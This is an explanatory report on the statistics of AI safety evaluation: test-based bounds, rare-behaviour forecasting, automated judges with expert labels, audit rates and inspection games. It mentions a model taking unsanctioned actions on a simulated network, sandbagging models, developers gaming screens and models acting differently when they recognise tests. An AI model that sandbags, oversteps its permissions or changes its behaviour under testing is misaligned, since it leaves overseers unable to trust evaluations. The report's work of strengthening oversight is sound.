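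High agreement between an automated judge and human experts doesn't show that the judge catches failures. If 1% of answers are failures, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 99% of the time and misses every failure. To measure the detection rate, the evaluator has to test the judge on answers the experts marked as failures.

### When the tests differ from real use

The bound applies only to the population from which the evaluator drew its cases. Suppose that 5% of real use is of a kind that the tests leave out, such as conversations in a language the experts don't speak. In the worst case the model fails every time in that 5%, and the bound for real use becomes:

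0.95 × bound from the tests + 0.05

After 300 independent tests with no failures, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 5.9%. After a million, it is still 5.0%, because more tests of the same kind can't bring the limit below the share of use that they leave out. If nobody knows how large that share is, the tests set no limit on the overall failure rate.

Anthropic's first search of its transcripts for break-ins had the same problem. It left out the set of transcripts that contained the incident, so scanning the rest more could not have found it.

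A test set that includes every kind of use but in the wrong proportions is easier to correct, because the evaluator can weight each kind by its share of real use. But if a tenth of real conversations are about medicine and only 3 of the 300 tests are, passing all three is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on medical questions. The evaluator then needs more medical tests, because weighting can't replace them. The gap between test results and real use is harder to measure when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, since the test cases may look exactly like real use.

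Changes to the model's settings can also make tests unrepresentative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses 43 runs in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate would be about 11% to 35%. But all 43 used the same kind of challenge, with internet access and without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models. The runs show that the model can behave this way, but they aren't a sound basis for estimating how often it would in ordinary use.

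### Forecasting rare behaviour from limited tests

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a prompt is to produce a dangerous answer. Two prompts may both produce safe answers even though the chance of a dangerous answer is one in a thousand for one and one in a billion for the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, which they call the *elicitation probability*. They use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the riskiest prompts will be in a much larger population.

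Jones and colleagues rely on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations. In an invented example, the most dangerous 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

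The method was tested on prompts asking for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by factors of thousands. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

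These are good results for predicting events a hundred times rarer than the test set could show directly, but a tenfold error can change whether a release is acceptable. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same population as the tests, so they don't cover attackers who learn from failed attempts. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, calculated from the model's word-by-word probabilities. An outside evaluator who can only read the model's answers would have to sample many answers to each prompt, which would cost much more.

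Later research has concentrated on measuring the risk of a single prompt with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling. They sample answers from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and correct for this by weighting each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

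Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and those answers have an average weight of 0.0005. The estimated rate for the real model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the real model 500 times would find no harmful answers about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of this size with their method. But the unsafe version must produce the same kinds of failure as the real model. If the unsafe version rarely produces one kind, the estimate can be far too low without any warning.

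Checking such estimates is also difficult. If the true rate is one in 10,000, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.01 percentage points, so it would score very well on an ordinary measure of error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure of error roughly relative to the true rate, which still works when the estimate is exactly zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily. Such a measure would make methods easier to compare, but it would not test whether Jones and colleagues' forecasts still hold for newer models and real attackers.

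### Showing that a capability is absent

More tests strengthen a claim about an average, such as "This model fails on fewer than 1% of requests like these." But a thousand clean tests do little to support the claim "This model cannot help build a biological weapon" if they all use the same weak prompt, because that claim is about the most that anyone could get from the model.

How strongly a test shows that a model lacks a capability depends on how hard the evaluators tried to bring it out. They might give the model better tools, allow it more attempts, break the task into steps or retrain it. Taylor and colleagues used retraining to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. If each new method still improves the results, the evaluators have not reached the model's limit.

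The tasks also have to be hard enough to set an upper bound on a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound without developing more hard tasks. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

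Proving that a capability exists is much easier, because one confirmed success is enough.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

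The three reviewers, who saw only Anthropic's internal report, describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after reading its comments.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It also acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

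Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their doubt about the methods matters because a reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being high-risk, and the company's methods report a low risk for 95% of low-risk models. If they also report a low risk for 70% of high-risk models, a reassuring report lowers the chance that the model is high-risk only from 10% to 7.6%. If they do so for just 10% of high-risk models, the chance falls to 1.2%. These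 figures are invented, but they show how reviewers can learn little from the conclusion of a long and careful report.

METR had raised similar concerns before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the company's alignment tests. In May, it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

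An argument based on limited capabilities also weakens as models improve. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to measure further progress.

By November, METR had much greater access for its work on automated research, including a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The access let METR question a specific finding, but readers cannot check most of its reasons. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration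 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### What an evaluator can claim

A small test set can support a precise statement about a particular version of a model, in particular conditions, on a particular kind of request. The evaluator should give the number of tests and failures, explain how it chose and grouped the cases, and report how reliably its graders recognise failures. It should also list what it did not test. For the 300 related prompts, a justified statement would be:

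> Evaluators tested this version of the model, with its normal safeguards on, using 300 customer requests from 30 randomly chosen families of 10. They found no failures. If the graders catch 80% of failures and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the failure rate on such requests is below about 4.5%, with 95% confidence. The evaluators did not test deliberate attacks or try to bring out hidden capabilities, so the result does not rule out dangerous capabilities.

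## Can automated scores make a few external results go further?

Experts may have time to judge only a few hundred of a model's outputs, while an automated judge can score thousands. Some of those scores will be wrong, but if experts check a random sample, the evaluator can use the results to correct the average for the whole set. This helps estimate averages, such as how often a model gives unacceptable medical advice. It doesn't replace work that software cannot do, such as a laboratory study with novices.

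### Correcting the average score

Uncorrected scores can put models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own. If several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, and the best model gets the lowest score. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B marked ten leading models on a multiple-choice benchmark. Its own accuracy was 79%, but its marks put the models badly out of order.

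Statisticians had a remedy long before AI. In 1938 Jerzy Neyman described *two-phase sampling* for surveys in which the information that researchers wanted was expensive but something related to it was cheap. They would collect the cheap information from a large sample and the expensive information from a random part of it. An evaluator can do the same:

1. Run the model on N randomly chosen test cases and have the automated judge score every output.
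2. Have experts label n of those outputs, chosen at random.
3. Subtract the score from the expert's label for each of the n outputs, and average the differences.
4. Add this average to the mean score of all N outputs.

If a failure counts as 1 and an acceptable output as 0, the formula is:

estimated failure rate = mean score of all N outputs + mean of (label − score) over the n labelled outputs

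Suppose the judge flags 300 of 2,000 outputs, or 15%. Experts label 200 of the 2,000 at random and find 20 failures. The judge had flagged 27 of those 200, including 18 of the 20 failures. The mean correction is (20 − 27)/200, or −3.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimated failure rate from 15% to 11.5%. The experts' labels alone would have given 10%. The combined estimate is higher because the judge flagged a larger share of the full set (15%) than of the 200 (13.5%), which suggests that failures were less common in the 200 than in the full set.

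The estimate is right on average, however poor the judge is. If the judge's scores are 3.5 points too high across all outputs, they will be too high by the same amount, on average, in a random sample, so the correction removes the error. If the judge passes everything, its mean score is zero and the estimate is simply the experts' own average.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. Its variance is:

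variance = σ²/N + (1/n − 1/N) × σ_d²

Here σ² is the variance of the expert labels and σ_d² is the variance of the differences between labels and scores. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if experts labelled all N outputs, and the second comes from labelling only n of them. In the example, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 200 labels alone. If the judge had flagged outputs by tossing a coin, the standard error would have been 4.0 points.

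The evaluator can avoid this loss by multiplying every score by the covariance of labels and scores divided by the variance of the scores. The multiplier is close to zero for a coin-tossing judge, which removes it from the calculation, and about 0.66 in the example. The variance then becomes:

variance = σ² × [(1 − R²)/n + R²/N]

R², the squared correlation between labels and scores, is 0.56 in the example, which means the scores explain 56% of the variation in the labels. The estimate becomes 11.0%, with a standard error of 1.5 points, which is as precise as an estimate from about 400 expert labels without scores. Calculating the multiplier from the same 200 labels introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

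*Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical framework from 2023, applies the same correction to predictions from any machine-learning model. The savings depend on how good the predictions are. According to Dorner and colleagues, an equivalent method from 2018 improved efficiency by only about 10% with the automated measures of text quality then available. In later studies with language models as judges, the scores rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%, and never doubled it.

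### How many labels to buy

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to divide it between scores and labels. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best division. In the notation used here, it is:

share of outputs to label = √[(cost of a score / cost of a label) × (1 − R²)/R²]

If the result is 1 or more, the judge isn't worth using and experts should label every output.

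*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) suggests illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgement and a cent or less for an automated one. At these prices and with an R² of 0.56, experts should label about 4% of the outputs. A budget of $1,000 would buy either 200 expert labels alone or 190 expert labels and 4,770 automated scores. The combination is as precise as about 408 expert labels alone, which would cost $2,040. The exact share matters little, since the earlier design, in which experts labelled 10% of 2,000 outputs, costs $1,020 and is almost as precise.

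These prices leave out the cost of running the model, which can be substantial on long agentic tasks. If each output cost $1 to generate, experts should label about 40% of them, and the judge would reduce the total cost by only about a sixth.

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) uses the variance formula to plan evaluations. To match the precision of 200 human reviews with scores that have an R² of 0.70, an evaluator needs only 65 human reviews if the judge scores 2,000 outputs. Scoring more outputs soon stops helping, because at least 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60 reviews are always needed. With a weak judge, extra scores barely help, even at first. If the target is the precision of 100 reviews and the R² is 0.1, doubling the scored outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the reviews needed only from 95 to 92.

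Kim's results are calculations, not a trial with real reviewers, and they require an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot gave 0.70 but the true value was 0.50, the 65 reviews would be equivalent to only about 126 reviews instead of 200. Kim therefore suggests planning with a deliberately low value of R². The method also treats human ratings as correct, so if experts overlook a failure, the correction moves the estimate towards their mistake.

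### Which outputs the experts should label

So far every output has had the same chance of getting an expert label. An evaluator can do better by dividing the outputs into groups, or *strata*, and labelling more of them where the scores are less reliable:

labels in a stratum ∝ size of the stratum × residual spread / √(cost of a label)

The residual spread is the standard deviation of the difference between the label and the adjusted score. If chemistry questions have three times the residual spread of an equally large set of history questions, chemistry should get three times as many labels. If each chemistry label also costs nine times as much, the two subjects should get the same number.

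Neyman derived a version of this rule in 1934. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends it to judges with different prices and unknown reliability. For each output, the method would spend that output's whole budget on the judge whose cost times variance is lowest. A judge that costs four times as much is therefore worth using only if its scores have less than a quarter of the variance. This assumes that every judge is right on average, which is doubtful for language models that share mistakes.

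The gain from using strata is often modest, and the largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%. In one of Kim's examples, a judge scores 500 outputs in each of two strata, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 reviews, the best plan uses 94, with 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second, while reviewing the same share of both would take about 101. A bad division does more harm. With 150 reviews in the first stratum and 45 in the second, the total rises to 195, but the result is only slightly more precise than with the best plan.

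Angelopoulos and colleagues give each output its own chance of being labelled, in proportion to the typical size of the judge's error on outputs like it. Dividing each correction by that chance keeps the estimate unbiased, as inverse-probability weights do in audits. They tested the method on 1,073 comparisons between answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. It needed about 40% of the budget that full labelling required to estimate, with a typical error of 5 points, how often GPT-4's answer was better.

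But in that test, the "expert" labels came from another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap judge had been trained to predict them. The evaluators had also used comparisons of other models to learn how to set the sampling rates. The gains were smaller when they had to learn this from the first 200 labels. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing outputs individually was hardly better than labelling a random share, because the judge's confidence varied little and poorly predicted its errors. Labelling a random share is safer for a first evaluation of a new kind of model.

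*CELEUS* (2026) combines targeted labelling with e-processes, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. In tests on three labelled benchmarks, with a target 95% interval no more than 5 points wide, small language models predicted where much larger ones would go wrong.

| Benchmark | Standard e-process | CELEUS without scores or targeting | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
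| Film-review sentiment | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| Academic questions | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| News topics | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard one. Adding the automated scores and targeted selection reduced the number of labels by 18% to 37%, but most of the full method's saving came from other features, such as never drawing the same case twice.

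The totals are also far more than a team of outside experts could supply. The method needs a very large pool of cases too, because its interval accounts for the chance that the pool differs from the wider population. With a pool of 2,000 cases, that uncertainty alone would make the interval about 6.6 points wide, so even labelling every case could not produce a 5-point interval.

### Using one model's labels to grade another

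An evaluator could save more by using expert labels from one model to correct the scores of several others. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this in *Causal Judge Evaluation* on 4,961 prompts and five language model configurations. GPT-5 replaced the experts, and a judge about 16 times cheaper scored every answer. They used a small set of GPT-5's labels to learn what label to expect for each of the cheaper judge's scores, then applied the same conversion to all five configurations.

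With labels for 5% of one configuration's answers, or 1% of all the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly, though one configuration was deliberately unhelpful and therefore easy to rank last. This cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 label everything, but the estimates were less precise than those from full labelling. Across all the sample sizes and label shares in the study, the method ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

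Labelling 5% was probably too little for precise estimates. In the runs with 1,000 prompts, about 90% of the variance at that share came from uncertainty in converting the scores. With labels 16 times as expensive as scores, this implies that the best share for evaluating a single configuration was about 17%. Using that share would have reduced the variance by about a quarter for the same money. The best share is sensitive to the 90% figure and would be only about 6% if conversion accounted for half the variance.

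The correction also has to hold for each model. It worked for three of the other four configurations but overrated the unhelpful one by 31 points out of 100. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking each new model with 50 to 200 expert labels and not reporting an absolute score if the check fails. Fifty labels can reveal a shift that large, but with the judge in the 2,000-output example, they would reliably detect only shifts of about 9 points or more, which is nearly as large as the failure rate. For a safety decision, the evaluator should correct the model's scores directly, using fresh labels of that model's outputs.

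*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that comparisons between models are more fragile than estimates for a single model, because a correction may suit one model better than the other. If the judge is more lenient towards one model, a shared correction can make that model appear safer.

Another approach is to measure how often the judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms, then work backwards:

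failure rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds these two error rates into its estimate. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison, the simple formula had a typical error of about 6 points, compared with 0.4 for their own method, partly because the formula ignores how confident the judge was. But when the labelled sample and the test set had different shares of positive cases, their method was wrong by up to 14 points and the formula by less than one. An evaluator whose labelled examples contain extra failures should therefore prefer the formula, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

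### The limit on what a judge can save

Kim's example with 65 reviews requires scores that explain 70% of the variation in expert labels (an R² of 0.7). Dorner and colleagues proved that R² is at most 0.5 when a judge makes at least as many errors as the model it grades but is right at least half the time. In that case, no unbiased method of the kind they study can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores.

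Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 100 errors. The judge is most informative if all its errors are false alarms, so that it flags the 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. R² is then 0.44, and 100 expert labels combined with the judge's scores are worth at most 180 labels without them. If the judge's 100 errors were all missed failures, it would flag nothing and would not reduce the number of expert labels needed.

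The savings in their experiments were usually below this limit. On the multiple-choice benchmark, they exceeded it only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the savings, but they stayed below half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they grade, and the limit depends on how the two compare.

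The proof assumes that the evaluator chooses outputs for labelling uniformly at random and doesn't use the content of the prompts. It covers every unbiased method for yes-or-no scores, but only prediction-powered inference for probabilities. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The limit is looser when judging is easier, and a judge that makes half as many errors as the model could reduce the labels needed by up to three quarters. Dorner and colleagues say that a judge trained for one task might also do better than their limit.

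Recent results that look like counterexamples mostly fit these exceptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues saved 60% of the budget with a judge trained to imitate the model that supplied the labels. Landesberg and Narayan report a 14-fold saving, but the estimates they compare are not equally precise. The scores and targeting in CELEUS saved less than half. Choosing which items to label more cleverly could in principle beat the limit, but when Dorner and colleagues tried stratified sampling on leading models, the scores rarely did better than halving the number of labels needed.

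Halving the number of expert labels needed is still valuable when experts are scarce. An evaluator should not plan for a larger reduction unless a pilot study shows that the judge makes far fewer errors than the model.

### Why rare failures still need many labels

The limit matters most for rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, a judge with 98% accuracy makes errors more often than the model fails. The table assumes unlimited free scores from a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs.

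| True failure rate | R² | Labels needed for the precision of 1,000 labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 276 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 443 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 870 |
| 0.1% | 0.015 | 985 |

The same judge reduces the number of labels needed by more than half when 10% of outputs fail, but by only 13% when 1% fail. Among 1,000 outputs with 10 failures, it correctly flags 9 failures but also flags about 50 acceptable outputs, so its flags are a poor guide to the number of failures.

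Labelling a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the passed ones appears to solve this. In 10,000 outputs with a 1% failure rate, the judge flags 585, including 90 of the 100 failures, and passes 9,415, including the other 10 failures. Neyman's rule would assign about 82 of 200 labels to flagged outputs and 118 to passed ones. According to the variance formula, the estimated failure rate would be as precise as one from about 740 labels chosen at random.

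But a safety evaluator usually needs an upper limit on the failure rate, and for that purpose the advantage disappears. The experts would find no failures among the 118 passed outputs about 88% of the time. The evaluator could then rule out only failure rates above 2.5% among passed outputs, so these outputs could still add up to 2.4 points to the overall rate. Adding the 0.9 points from flagged outputs gives an upper limit of about 3.3%, even if the evaluator knew the flagged share exactly. Labelling 200 outputs chosen at random, and finding the expected two failures, would give a slightly lower limit of 3.1%.

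The variance formula makes the targeted plan look better because it assumes the judge misses very few failures. The evaluator can confirm this assumption only by having experts label many outputs that the judge passed, just as it takes random audits to find out what a screen misses.

Small samples can also make the correction look more certain than it is. If the experts agree with the judge on all 200 labelled outputs, the mean correction and its estimated variance are both zero, as if the judge were perfect. But a judge that is wrong on 1% of outputs would still match the experts on all 200 about 13% of the time. The evaluator should instead calculate an exact upper limit on the judge's error rate, as it would after a set of tests with no failures.

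Automated scores are much more useful for finding rare failures than for ruling them out. In the example, experts would find about 15 failures in 100 flagged outputs, compared with one in 100 outputs chosen at random. If a single failure would hold the model back, experts should read the flagged outputs first. If they find nothing serious, they still need to read a large random sample of the outputs that the judge passed.

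## What changes when developers or models can respond to the rule?

The calculations so far treat a test's error rates as fixed. But developers choose which versions to submit, learn from the results, and may train a model on material that resembles the test. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Each of these can raise the chance that a dangerous model passes, even if nobody means to cheat.

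### Submitting variants until one passes

A plan with a consumer's risk of 5% accepts one unacceptable model in 20. If a developer submits ten unacceptable variants and the evaluator tests each on fresh random cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is true even if the variants are identical, because each new sample of cases is another chance of a lucky result.

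*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some developers test variants privately and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before releasing Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the statistical argument.

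Singh and colleagues propose that the site permanently publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. If a testing plan has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable model, three submissions would have a 14% chance of getting at least one through. But a limit on simultaneous tests doesn't stop a developer from submitting three more variants later.

An evaluator could instead make each new attempt harder to pass. If the consumer's risk is 2.5% for the first submission and halves with each further submission, the total risk across all submissions can never exceed 5%. With a tolerable failure rate of 1% and an intolerable one of 10%, the first submission would need 70 tests and the second 79, with two failures allowed in each case. The third would need 103 tests, with three failures allowed. A developer that has really fixed a fault would still have a good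 chance of passing.

This works only for attempts that the evaluator can count. Developers can run an automated screen privately as often as they like. If the screen's 10% miss rate were entirely due to chance, the screen would miss at least one of ten variants of an over-threshold model 65% of the time.

### Training towards a known screen

Training on material similar to a test can raise a model's score much more than its general ability. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks.

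Training could similarly lower a model's score on a safety screen without removing the dangerous ability. Under the score distributions assumed earlier for the 200 releases, if over-threshold models scored one standard deviation lower, the screen's sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 61%. It would flag 6 of the 10 over-threshold models instead of 9, and the experts would see the other 4 only if random audits selected them.

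A team that adjusts a model until the screen stops flagging it may correct the flagged behaviour on the tested cases but unintentionally leave it unchanged elsewhere.

### What a reused test set gives away

Expert-written test cases are expensive, so evaluators have good reason to reuse them. But if a developer uses the results to improve the next version of its model, that version is no longer independent of the test set, and its score may be too high.

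Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They simulated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by a simulated coin toss. Half the records formed a *holdout set*, which an analyst keeps back to check conclusions. The simulated analyst selected 500 measurements that seemed to predict the label in both halves, combined them, and checked the result on the same holdout set. The combination appeared to be right more than 63% of the time, although its true accuracy was 50%.

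The proposed remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls access to the holdout set. For each question, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst receives the training average and learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst receives the holdout average with random noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

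The main result is that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits, or mistakes a chance pattern for a real one, grows more slowly than the square of that size. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, considers the harder problem of answering every question from the protected data. The data needed then grows with the square root of the number of questions, which is nearly the best possible for any computationally efficient method.

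Neither result helps with a small external test set. Under the 2015 theorem, answering 100 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.4 million test cases, and the guarantee would end the first time the analyst overfitted. Dwork and colleagues say the theorem's settings are not intended for direct use. Looser settings worked in their simulation, but that simulation still used 10,000 holdout records.

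Another of their arguments is more useful here because it limits the damage according to how much the results reveal. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing a test on fresh cases, and an evaluator reuses a hidden test set but tells the developer only whether each model passed. A developer that keeps failing learns very little, so the chance that an unacceptable model passes within ten attempts is at most 10 × 5%, or 50%, compared with 40% if every attempt used fresh cases. This limit doesn't hold if the evaluator lists the failed cases, since the developer might fix only those.

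Developers need details of the failed cases to fix real faults. An evaluator could disclose those cases, retire them, and write new ones for the next version. OpenAI did something similar when it rebuilt ExploitBench with newer software flaws in case Astra had seen the old answers.

Test cases can also leak through the developer's own systems. A developer that hosts its model for Chatbot Arena receives every prompt visitors send to the model. The European Commission's code of practice therefore bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' permission.

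### How often must an evaluator inspect?

Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied inspections of people who may want to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys this work, which began with arms control and spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. It extends the ordinary statistical test to cases where the inspected party chooses its behaviour with the test in mind.

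Suppose a developer would gain G by concealing a danger. If an audit catches it, the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty P. The evaluator audits with probability q, and each audit detects a violation with probability d. The developer's expected profit from the violation is:

(1 − qd) × G − qd × P

Complying earns nothing extra, so the violation stops paying when this expression falls below zero:

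q > G / (d × (G + P))

If the gain is 1, the penalty is 9 and audits detect 90% of violations, the evaluator must audit slightly more than 1/(0.9 × 10), or about 11%, of models.

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the equivalent condition for arms control and applies similar reasoning to Munich's public transport. Dodging the fare doesn't pay if the chance of inspection is greater than the fare divided by the fine. Munich's figures roughly met this condition, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

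The size of the penalty matters a lot. The table applies the formula to the 172 models that pass the screen each year, using a detection rate of 90%.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Audit rate needed | Audits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.1% | 2 |
| 9 | 11% | 19 |
| 1 | 56% | 96 |
| 0.25 | 89% | 153 |
| 0.1 | Over 100% | Impossible |

When the penalty is less than about a ninth of the gain, even auditing every model won't deter a violation. Deterrence is also harder if the developer keeps its gain after an audit exposes the violation, for example because an early release has already won customers. The required audit rate is then G/(d × P). A penalty equal to the gain, which deters at an audit rate of 56% in the table, would then fail to deter even if every model were audited.

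The 19 audits would take 380 team-days at 20 business days each, in addition to the 560 for the flagged models. With only 4 audits a year, the penalty would have to be about 47 times the gain. The voluntary pledges in the White House accord are unlikely to carry a penalty that large, so auditors hired under the accord may find problems but do little to deter them.

The model assumes that developers know the odds and respond only to expected profit. But many will comply because they care about safety or their reputation, and others may wrongly expect to escape detection. The 11% figure is therefore more useful as a guide to how audit rates and penalties trade off than as a target.

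### Why selection should be random

Under a fixed escalation threshold, models that score below the threshold have no chance of external evaluation. A developer that keeps a dangerous model's score below the threshold therefore faces no chance of detection, so no penalty can deter it. Random audits give every model some chance of external evaluation, whatever its score.

Random checks can't replace the threshold. If experts chose 11% of the 200 releases at random and ignored the scores, they would examine only about 1 of the 10 over-threshold models. The best use of the experts is to examine the flagged models and a random sample of the rest.

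The audit rate can vary by model. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should put more effort into cases where violations are more profitable. If concealing a danger in a flagship model were worth three times as much, and the penalty stayed at 9, the evaluator would have to audit 28% of flagships.

If developers can count the audits, they can tell when a fixed annual quota has run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an arms-control game in which an inspector who commits to a strategy can deter violations as long as some inspections remain. After the last inspection, the other side can violate without being caught. Similarly, an evaluator that used up its 19 audits by October could not use audits to deter violations until January.

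The evaluator can avoid this by running a separate draw for each model, with an 11% chance of selection. The number of audits would then usually be between about 11 and 27 a year, so the evaluator would need some spare capacity.

Announcing the audit rate also helps. If every developer complied, audits would produce only costs and false alarms, and the evaluator would be tempted to stop. Developers could foresee this, and some would break the rules. In Avenhaus's model, an inspector who can raise false alarms achieves full compliance only by publicly committing to a strategy and convincing the other side that it will follow through. A regulator could make its commitment more credible by paying for the year's audits in advance.

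### When the model recognises the test

A financial penalty gives a developer a reason to comply, but it doesn't directly stop a model from behaving differently when it is being tested. Fortune (2025) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed that evaluators were checking whether it would flatter their political views, and asked them to be honest about it. The evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy". The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a study of 1,000 transcripts, which found that leading models were surprisingly good at distinguishing tests from real use.

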